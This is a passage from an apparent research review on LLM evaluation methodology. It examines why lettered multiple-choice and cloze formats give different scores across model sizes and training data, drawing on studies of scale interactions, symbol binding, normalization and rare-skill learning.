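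Log odds also magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. A drop from 99% to 98% is 0.70 in log odds, while a drop from 50% to 49% is only 0.04. For a very strong or very weak model, one or two questions can therefore determine how large the gap looks. Percentage points have the opposite problem, because they compress differences near the ends of the scale.

### Interactions that vanish when the scale changes

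Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when the effect of format depends on model size. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to interpret interactions, because whether one appears can depend on the unit of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The benefit of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if it is measured in minutes, but not if it is measured in kilometers per hour.

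Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions remain when the measurement scale changes. In one invented experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops more in the condition where it started lower. The psychologist wants to know whether the stored information also loses quality faster in that condition, but nobody knows the exact curve that turns quality into a recall score. Loftus drew four possible curves. Under two of them, people forgot faster in that condition, under one the difference in forgetting disappeared, and under one it reversed.

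If all we know is that more of the hidden quantity gives a higher score, an interaction is sure to survive a change of scale only if the lines on the graph cross or touch. When one condition starts ahead and ends behind, no rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can remove the interaction. When the lines only draw closer together toward the top of the graph, such a rescaling may remove it, and a shrinking demand gap usually looks like this when plotted against model size.

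Few published interactions pass this test. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as clearly safe. They also argue that log odds don't solve the problem, because a scale that suits the statistics may not match the process that produced the scores.

By this standard, Hu and Frank's comparisons across model sizes are mostly ambiguous. Song and colleagues' later grammar result is clearer. Direct measurement scored higher in the smaller models, and prompts scored higher in the largest. A constant penalty for prompting can't produce this reversal, since it would keep prompt scores lower at every size. The k and s model can't produce it either, unless s can fall below 1 in the direct method too. The models also differed in training, so size alone may not explain the reversal.

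OLMo 7B's training run is a borderline case. Its direct score on word prediction leveled off while its prompted score kept climbing. If the direct score had truly stopped rising, no rescaling of the scores could make its gains equal the prompted score's. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on results near a ceiling, where small differences are hard to detect. The direct score probably has a ceiling well short of perfect, because no model can predict the last word of every passage with certainty.

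### Separating ability from the test

Designers of exams have long used *item response theory* to estimate the ability of the people taking a test separately from the properties of its questions. One common version gives the chance of a right answer as:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is ability, β is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing right, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A format that raises β by a fixed amount imposes a constant penalty, now with guessing taken into account. A format with s stuck at 0.5 instead lowers the top of the curve, so even a model that knew everything would score only 62.5% on a four-option test.

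*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this curve to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. The paper converted each score p into log odds adjusted for guessing, essentially ln((p − c)/(1 − p)). For the small model in the table that scores 55% and 28%, the adjustment widens the gap from 1.15 in ordinary log odds to 2.77. Near chance, the adjusted figure is very unstable, and a score at or below chance has no adjusted value.

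In Kearns's *structured capabilities model*, a language model's size influences a few underlying capabilities, which determine its adjusted scores. The approach treats whatever these capabilities don't explain as error specific to one benchmark, so that the benchmark's quirks don't distort the capability estimates. It predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better than an existing method in 12 of 19 trials, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

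When Kearns analyzed raw percentages and left out model size, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size that disappears once the analysis includes size. However, a version with adjusted log odds and no information about size also gave 41%, so here too most of the drop seems to have come from the change in measurement scale.

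All 19 sets of questions use the letter format, which limits what this analysis can show about demands. If small models are bad at giving letters, their scores fall on every set at once, and the analysis counts the loss as low capability. The error terms can capture only what is specific to one set. Kearns would have needed the same questions in more than one format to separate k from s.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to "5+", to rate questions on demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale.

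On natural science, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an estimated ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62%. Adding many copies of the test's hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Guessing is measured separately, so a question with four options counts as 75% "unguessable" whatever its subject.

In the simplest use of these scales, strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues would predict that a model with level 2 of an ability fails a question that demands level 4, however strong its other abilities are. The k and s model works similarly, because it multiplies the two and so a model needs both. If a format instead set every model back by the same amount, enough knowledge could outweigh the effect of any format.

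The scales cannot show which of these is true of test formats. None specifically covers linking an answer to a letter, so the same question would probably get similar ratings in cloze and letter formats.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend *matching*, which means adjusting a test until the groups start from the same score. A tester could give a small model easier questions than a large one, so that both score 85% in the less demanding format, and then switch both to the demanding one. A constant drop of one unit would take both to 68%. If s is 0.1 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one, they would fall to 31% and 82%. Rescaling could not explain this difference, because equal scores stay equal on every scale. The easier questions would need to be similar to the harder ones in length and layout, or they might also make the format easier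 to handle.

In Chen and Jumelet's study, the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models have nearly equal direct scores in English but very different demand gaps. This is evidence against the demand having the same effect on every model, though the direct scores are so close to 100% that they could hide a real difference in ability.

Even a single model could provide useful evidence. The tester would sort the questions by how reliably the model answers them in the less demanding format, then measure how far accuracy falls on each group in the demanding format. If the demanding format lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by one unit on every question, accuracy falls by 7.5 points on questions the model gets right 95% of the time and by 23 points on those it gets right 50% of the time. If the format instead makes the model guess among four options half the time, whatever the question, accuracy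 falls most on the questions it answers most reliably. If k is the probability that the model answers without guessing in the less demanding format, accuracy falls from 96% to 61% at k = 0.95 and from 62.5% to 44% at k = 0.5.

Three formats and three model sizes allow a check that works even when the right scale is unknown. Loftus illustrates it with invented scores, relabeled here.

| Format | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
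|---|---|---|---|
| Least demanding | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Most demanding | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that on some hidden scale each score reflects the model's ability minus a penalty for the format, and that each format's penalty is the same for every model. The medium model in the least demanding format (70%) beats the large model in the intermediate one (65%). The small model in the intermediate format (45%) beats the medium model in the most demanding one (35%). When these two inequalities are added, the medium model's ability and the intermediate format's penalty appear on both sides and cancel, which implies that the small model in the least demanding format should beat the large model in the most demanding one. But the small model scores 50% and the large model 55%, so no scale can make each format's penalty the same for all three models in this table.

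Scores are noisy, so a small violation might be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a change of scale could remove an interaction. Hu and Frank compared only two formats for each ability, too few for the three-by-three check. But they released their data, so other researchers can at least check whether the gap still shrinks after adjusting for guessing.

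Testers could also measure s directly by putting questions that every model can answer into the demanding format. If the k and s model is right, this s and the k from the easier format should predict the score on the real test with no further adjustment. Such questions are easy to write for the letter format, because the tester can state the answer in the prompt and ask only for its letter.

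## Multiple-choice letters: a skill that arrives with scale

To answer the question about Earth's core in letter format, a language model has to read the four options, pick iron, find the letter next to it and output "B". Only the second step takes any knowledge of geology. A model that can't connect answers with letters may therefore score 25% in letter format, no better than guessing, and still do well with cloze, which involves no letters.

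Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested the letter steps alone with questions that give away the answer. One question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. They labeled the options A to D, 1 to 4, or Q, Z, R and X. Every model wrote the right word every time when asked for the color itself, but some could not reliably give its label, so not knowing the answer can't explain their errors.

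### Whether the choice survives reordering

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, introduced the idea of symbol binding and measured it by shuffling the options. They gave a model each question with the options in every possible order and noted which answer it chose each time, going by the content and ignoring the letter. For a question with n options, the score is:

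agreement = (number of orders in which the model gives its most common answer) / n!

Four options can appear in 4! = 24 orders. If a model picks iron in 18 of them, its agreement for that question is 75%. The researchers average this over all questions and call the result the *proportion of plurality agreement*.

A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option is labelled A in six of the 24 orders. No model can score lower. Picking at random would give about 35%, because one option is usually picked more often than the others by chance. A score near 25% therefore suggests that the model keeps choosing the same letter.

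The measure ignores correctness, so a model that always picks quartz scores 100% even though quartz is wrong. But knowledge can still affect the score. If a model assigns iron and magma about the same probability, it may choose whichever is listed first, and its agreement will drop even if it matches letters to answers perfectly.

Robinson and colleagues tested seven models on 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Three scored near 25%: GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters; CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on computer code; and the smaller of two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 scored higher than these three and higher than Jurassic-1, a larger model with 178 billion parameters. The larger InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. Worked examples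 in the prompt raised agreement across the models, especially for GPT-3.

The difference between the two InstructGPT models suggests that size matters. But Codex and the larger InstructGPT started out as GPT-3 and have as many parameters, so size can't explain their lead over it. The next table compares the accuracy of these three models, in percent, when the prompt includes five worked examples. The cloze figure is the highest from three ways of scoring the answers. StoryCloze asks for the ending of a short story, and RACE-m contains reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren.

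| Model | OpenBookQA: cloze, letters | StoryCloze: cloze, letters | RACE-m: cloze, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4, 41.4 | 76.4, 70.8 | 57.2, 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4, 77.4 | 82.4, 97.6 | 66.8, 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6, 83.0 | 84.0, 97.4 | 67.0, 89.2 |

GPT-3 does better with cloze on all three datasets, while the other two models do better with letters. On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT's best cloze score is only one point above GPT-3's, but its letter score is 36 points above GPT-3's. A tester who used only letters would overestimate how much science the extra training had taught the model.

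### Deciding on an answer and finding its letter

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used *activation patching* to find where in the model the choice of letter is made. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on a question whose right answer was A, and again on the same question with the right answer moved to B. The model got both right. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the second run. If the model now answers B, the state from the second run must already have carried the choice at that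 layer.

Replacing the state before layer 24 generally left the answer at A, while replacing it at layer 24 or later switched the answer to B. The researchers traced the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head. In later layers, a few other heads raised the score of the chosen letter above the rest. Layer 24 had the same role in the color questions and in HellaSwag, a much harder test that asks for the best continuation of a passage. The model seems to use the same mechanism to choose a letter whatever the question is about.

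Models take more layers to settle on the right label when the labels are unusual. The researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters made a similar late switch. This may be why some models struggle with unfamiliar labels.

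Those interventions all targeted the last token, so they could miss a decision the model had made earlier in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such early decisions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used ARC-Easy questions to train *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a hidden state. Right after the last option, probes could already identify the correct choice from the middle layers. At the next tokens, "Answer: (", they could do so only from later layers.

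When the labels run from A to D in order, the second option is always B, so this result could concern either the content or the letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the labels while leaving the options in place, so that the second option might be labelled D. Right after the options, the probe still identified the position of the right answer but not its new letter, while near the point where the model answers, the reverse was true. Both models therefore appear to choose the content first and then look up its letter.

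A probe can read information that the model never uses, so the researchers also overwrote the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, and only that part, with values from a prompt that had a different correct letter. Overwriting it immediately after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but the effect rose sharply at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer. The evidence that the late signal controls the letter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model uses an earlier decision.

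Another intervention does show that information attached to the individual options matters. Wong and colleagues found a signal at the line break after each option that indicated whether that option was correct. They took a prompt whose answer was A and swapped that option with another, so that a different letter was right. Then they restored the original signals after both options, which marked A as correct again. This recovered 75% to 87% of the score that the letter A had lost in the Llama model, and 38% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. The models' choice of letter therefore depends partly on this signal, even when the text beside the letter is wrong.

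Both studies describe models that can already answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues picked the best performer from each family and used patching only on questions it answered correctly. Wong and colleagues used two fairly small models and one prompt layout. Their results show how the skill works once a model has it, but give less insight into what a failing model lacks.

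### When letters start to work

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters for their testing standard, OLMES, using both formats on ten benchmarks, with five worked examples. One benchmark, MMLU, is a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent for 11 of the models, ordered by their overall results. Random guessing would score about 25%.

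| Model | ARC-Challenge: letters | ARC-Challenge: cloze | MMLU: letters | MMLU: cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
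| Llama2-13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

On ARC-Challenge, eight weak models scored between 24% and 28% with letters and between 31% and 50% with cloze. Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B had similar letter scores, although their cloze scores differed by 18 points.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a model can use letters. StableLM2-1.6B is the exception among the weaker models, scoring 50.6% with letters. Falcon-7B has over four times as many parameters and does slightly better with cloze, yet it is near chance with letters. OLMo-7B-0424 is the same size as the earlier OLMo-7B, but on ARC-Challenge it scores 5 points higher with cloze and 40 points higher with letters.

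The weak models score higher with cloze and the strong ones score higher with letters, so the lines for the two formats would cross on a graph. By Loftus's rule, no change of measurement scale can remove such an interaction. The models also differ in their training, but Gu and colleagues found the same crossing within a single training run. Early in training, OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on MMLU with letters but above chance with cloze. After about 400 billion tokens, its letter score began to climb and overtook its cloze score, which leveled off.

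Wiegreffe and colleagues' results on color questions help explain this rise. They tested saved copies of the base model from a slightly later Olmo release, also with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. Even copies that did poorly on harder benchmarks could answer the color questions, so the model had acquired the letter skill separately from the knowledge those benchmarks test.

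The copy from step 100,000 usually ranked the right letter first, but only by a small margin. With much more training, the model put nearly all its probability on that letter. Much of this later progress therefore did not show up in accuracy. A small margin also makes it easier for a slight preference for one letter to change the answer.

Gu and colleagues conclude that testers should run both formats and report the higher score. On ARC-Challenge, that means reporting Falcon-7B's cloze score of 49.7% and Llama3-8B's letter score of 79.3%. The two formats test the models differently, but each score is the better estimate of what that model can do. One drawback is that the higher of two noisy scores tends to be slightly too high.

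### Why cloze holds back a strong model

Llama3-70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze, so it makes nearly five times as many errors with cloze. Cloze therefore understates this model's ability, which violates the k and s model's assumption that the less demanding format, here cloze, adds no obstacle of its own.

In the cloze format, the model can't compare the options because its input contains only the question and one answer at a time. For example, one ARC-Challenge question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together: dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil or palms covered with lotion. A person would compare these and pick the surface with the most friction, but the cloze input doesn't show that the choice is between dry and slippery hands. "None of the above" fails in this format for the same reason.

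Gu and colleagues also mention a hybrid format that lists the options but scores the text of each answer, so the model can compare the options without having to answer with a letter. Models' scores on this format usually fall between their scores on the other two. For strong models, this suggests that seeing the options accounts for some, but not all, of the letter format's advantage.

The wording of the answer options also distorts cloze scores. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, the right one may get a low probability because Shakespeare's English is rare. Robinson and colleagues measured the effect of such surface features by altering the answer options given to Codex. Random capital letters lowered its cloze accuracy by 12.4 points on average and its letter accuracy by 1.3. Random extra spaces lowered them by 10.3 and 0.5 points.

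Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. Testers try to correct for length and rarity by *normalizing* the scores, and Gu and colleagues compared four ways of doing so. In an example with invented numbers, the right answer is "whirlpool bath" and a wrong one is "bathtub". Each has two tokens, and counting the space in front, "whirlpool bath" has 15 characters and "bathtub" has 8. After the question, the log probability is −7 for "whirlpool bath" and −5 for "bathtub". After the word "Answer:" alone, it is −14 for "whirlpool bath" and −9 for "bathtub".

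| Method | How to compute the score | "bathtub" | "whirlpool bath" | Benchmarks in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Log probability after the question | −5.0 | −7.0 | BoolQ, WinoGrande |
| Token | Divide by the number of tokens | −2.5 | −3.5 | None |
| Character | Divide by the number of characters | −0.63 | −0.47 | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | Subtract the log probability after "Answer:" alone | 4.0 | 7.0 | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |

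Each method selects the answer with the highest score, so the first two give "bathtub" and the last two give "whirlpool bath". PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Gu and colleagues use it where the answers tend to contain unusual phrases. PMI requires extra computation, so on other benchmarks they mostly divide by the number of characters, which generally gave the best or nearly the best scores there.

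BoolQ needs no correction because its answers, "yes" and "no", are single tokens. Dividing scores by character count would favor "yes" just for having one more letter. In WinoGrande, the two candidate sentences differ in a word in the middle, and the tester scores the identical text that follows, so normalization makes no difference.

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of format. On OpenBookQA, Pythia-1B scores 20.2% without normalization, which is below chance, and 40.4% with PMI. On PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks, the 15 models average 77.6% with character normalization and 64.1% with PMI. The fixed choices in the table lower accuracy by at most about one point on average, compared with picking the best method for each model afterwards. But even the best method gives Llama3-70B 69.0% on ARC-Challenge.

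Cloze keeps its advantage longest on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where answering amounts to continuing a text. Llama3-70B scores 89.1% with letters and 89.5% with cloze on HellaSwag, and 79.6% with letters and 84.1% with cloze on WinoGrande. Gu and colleagues wondered whether stronger models would eventually do better with letters on these benchmarks too. In their extended list of 40 models, Qwen2.5-72B does better with letters on both.

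### Newer models from 0.6 to 24 billion parameters

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on eight benchmarks. They tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. The table gives average accuracy in percent without worked examples.

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze | Letters minus cloze |
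|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tasks. The benchmarks that favor letters consist of questions, often ones that call for a comparison, while the other three require continuing a text.

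The prompts probably exaggerate the gaps in both directions. The cloze prompt was the bare question without the word "Answer:", so nothing indicated that an answer should follow. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters scored 31.1% with cloze. One worked example raised this to 70.8%, while its letter score stayed at about 85%. On HellaSwag, the prompt put the letter format at a disadvantage instead, because it listed four continuations without an instruction to choose one. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter base model scored 25.2% with this prompt, and one example raised that to 74.6%. A single example can't have taught these models common sense, so it must have shown them what kind of answer the test required.

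Worked examples generally help the weaker format more, which narrows the mismatch, but even ten examples often fail to eliminate it. The researchers also divided scores by token count on every benchmark, which limits cloze performance on OpenBookQA. Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.2% there with ten examples. Gu and colleagues got 50.0% for the closely related Llama3-8B when they divided by token count, but 56.2% with PMI.

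Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question. On average, it beat the better single format by 7.4 points on PIQA and 5.7 on HellaSwag. They interpret these gains as a better view of the models' hidden abilities. However, by their description, the classifier's input includes the position of the right answer, which alone could produce the gains.

On HellaSwag, Llama-3.2-1B scores 25.1% with letters, about what it would get by always giving the same letter. A classifier with access to the correct answers could choose the letter format whenever that letter is right, and cloze the rest of the time. Since the model's cloze accuracy is 62.7%, the combined score would be 25.1% + 74.9% × 62.7%, or about 72%. Lee and colleagues report 71.8%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88.1%, compared with their reported 88.4%.

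The paper's appendix lists the results for each model. The next table gives each base model's letter score minus its cloze score, in percentage points, with five worked examples.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | −3.6 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | +15.4 | −33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | +20.0 | −22.6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | +17.2 | −36.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | +19.6 | −32.7 |
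| Mistral Small | 24 | +23.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | +16.4 | −7.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | +19.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | +23.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | +22.5 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | +23.9 | +8.9 |

Within each family, the balance between cloze and letters mostly shifts toward letters as models grow, although in Qwen3 it changes little above 4 billion parameters. With five examples, the smallest Llama model does better with cloze on all eight benchmarks, while the largest Qwen3 model does better with letters on all eight, including HellaSwag. The better format for a given benchmark therefore varies more between models than the averages suggest.

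The smallest Llama model gets worse at answering with letters when it is given worked examples. Its letter score on ARC-Easy falls from 67.4% without examples to 37.9% with ten, while its cloze score rises from 55.0% to 70.0%. Whether this model seems able to do multiple choice therefore depends on how many examples the tester includes. The Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters is even smaller, but its letter score on the same questions rises slightly, from 81.4% to 83.8%. Size can't explain that difference, though practice on test formats during training might.

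## Training data: how much text, and what kind, before a format works

A language model may fail at a test format because it has too few parameters, it was trained on too little text, or that text included too little practice with the format. Released models rarely differ in only one of these ways. For example, the two Gemma models in Hu and Frank's experiments differed in both size and amount of training text. Developers also change the mix of texts between model generations.

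### What size and text contribute to prediction

Developers track training by the *loss*, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token as it comes up. A lower loss means better prediction. A common formula relates the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is often uncertain. Researchers estimate the positive constants A, B, α and β from finished training runs. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. More text shrinks only the third term, so a model trained on unlimited text would still have a loss of L₀ + A/N^α.

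The next table illustrates this with invented constants: L₀ = 1.7, A = 400, B = 2,000, and α = β = 1/3.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 8 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 0.40 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
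| 27 billion | 1 trillion | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.03 |

More training text can partly make up for a model's small size. With 8 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model predicts text as well as the 8-billion model does with 0.3 trillion. But no amount of text brings it to a loss of 2.03, which the 27-billion model reaches with one trillion tokens. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) start from this argument and separate the part of a large model's advantage that a smaller model could recover with more text from the part that it never could. They also warn that the formula may not hold for unlimited text.

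The formula can't show which skills a model lacks, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the letter that answers a four-option multiple-choice question. A model that goes from guessing among the four letters to giving the right one with certainty lowers its average loss by only about 0.0000014. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ completely in whether they can answer with letters.

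### Why a small model may never learn a rare skill

To find out what small models miss, Huang and colleagues first studied a simplified system that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task depends on several *features*, which are patterns in the input. Features differ in *strength*, which is how much they matter for getting a task right. The *width* of the system is the number of features it can represent.

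A missing feature adds to the average error in proportion to how often its task comes up and how strong the feature is. Huang's group therefore defines:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A system with room for N features has the lowest error when it keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. For example, a feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.005, so it takes precedence over a feature of strength 0.01 in a task that makes up 20% of the data, which has a utility of 0.002. The features left out most often belong to rare tasks and to complex tasks whose strength is spread over many weak features. When the researchers trained systems of different widths, the errors on each task closely matched this rule. Training for up to ten times as long did not improve the results.

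Suppose the features of common tasks have utilities of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with the i-th at 1/i². Using a test format requires one more feature, whose utility is 1/10,000. A system of width 50 fills up with common features, the weakest of which has a utility of 1/2,500, four times that of the format feature. At width 100, the weakest common feature has a utility of 1/10,000, so the format feature ties with it for the last place. A wider system has room for both.

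Training on a format more often has the same effect as making the model wider. If the format came up four times as often, its utility would be 1/2,500 and the tie would occur at width 50. With these utilities, quadrupling a task's frequency halves the width it needs.

This rule describes the best arrangement for a given width, and the researchers also worked out how training leads to it. Each batch of examples adjusts parameters that all the tasks share. The common tasks cause large adjustments as long as the system still gets much of them wrong, which a narrow system always does. These adjustments erase the little that the system learns from an example of a rare task before the next rare example arrives. A wide system soon makes few errors on the common tasks, so the adjustments they cause become small. What it learns from one rare example then lasts until the next, and the system can build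 on it.

Huang and colleagues tested this by varying the gaps between examples of a rare task. They withheld the task for a number of steps, then supplied enough examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps led to worse learning at every width, so learning depended on more than the total number of examples. The decline was far steeper in narrow systems.

#### The same pattern in language models

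The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed two artificial tasks into this text that were unlikely to appear elsewhere. Both used a set of 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. In the comparison task, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to predict how two of them compared. In the other task, the tokens stood for numbers, and the model had to do *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock.

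Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only if it had learned the rule. The researchers varied how often the training examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. On modular addition, only the larger models trained on frequent examples went from memorizing those examples to solving new ones.

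Models also did worse here when the gaps between comparison examples were longer. The researchers tested several schedules, ranging from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch, and kept the total number of examples the same.

The researchers looked for interference directly by comparing the adjustments that ordinary text caused with the adjustment that would most improve the comparison task. On their measure, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. Most of that model's apparent progress on the task was a chance effect of learning other things.

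Huang and colleagues did not test evaluation formats, so applying their account to formats is an inference, though a plausible one for answer letters. Lettered exam questions are presumably rare in ordinary web text, and the ability to link an answer to its letter helps predict few other tokens. A small model would then use its limited capacity for grammar and common facts, and forget what it learned from one page of exam questions before it reached the next. The study also used artificial tasks much simpler than exam questions, and did not cover models above 4 billion parameters or small models trained far longer than usual.

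If the inference is right, a small model should be able to use letters once its training text contains enough of them. A short period of concentrated training on letters should also work, because in this account the model could always represent the skill, and only competition from other tasks kept it from doing so.

### A small model that can use letters

StableLM2-1.6B, the exception among the weaker models in Gu and colleagues' comparison, fits the first of these predictions. The next table shows it alongside two OLMo models. The OLMo token counts come from Hu and Frank, and the averages cover all ten benchmarks in the comparison. Random guessing would average about 33%.

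| | OLMo-1B | StableLM2-1.6B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 3 trillion | 2 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 1.8 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Average with letters | 32.3% | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| Average with cloze | 55.1% | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| Benchmarks on which letters beat cloze | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

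StableLM2-1.6B took about as much compute to train as OLMo-1B and less than a fifth as much as OLMo-7B, and it trained on less text than either. OLMo-7B scores slightly higher than StableLM2-1.6B in the cloze format, so it seems to have learned at least as much of the material the benchmarks test. But it scores more than 20 points lower when the models answer with letters. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of text can explain this gap.

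The content of the training text might affect whether a format works. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) lists all of the model's training data. Most of it is web pages, with smaller amounts of code, books, academic papers and other sources. The developers also rewrote several existing datasets as tasks such as question answering, summarization and judging the sentiment of a text, and combined them with a set of instructions and answers. This material is only about 1% of the training text, but that is still 20 billion tokens, counting three passes through it.

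The developers also trained trial models on different mixtures of text and used benchmark scores to help choose the final mixture. This can favor text that prepares a model for benchmarks, even if nobody adds test-like questions on purpose.

This comparison can't prove that the rewritten data taught the model to use letters. The StableLM and OLMo training texts differ in many other ways, and question answering doesn't have to involve letters. A direct test would be to retrain StableLM2-1.6B with ordinary web text in place of that 1%.

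### Giving 56 models the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to compare models without retraining them from scratch. They use *training on the test task* to mean any use of knowledge about a test to shape training, such as adding instructions and exam-style questions or choosing the data by benchmark scores. The term excludes training on the actual test questions, which researchers regard as cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but say it makes scores hard to compare.

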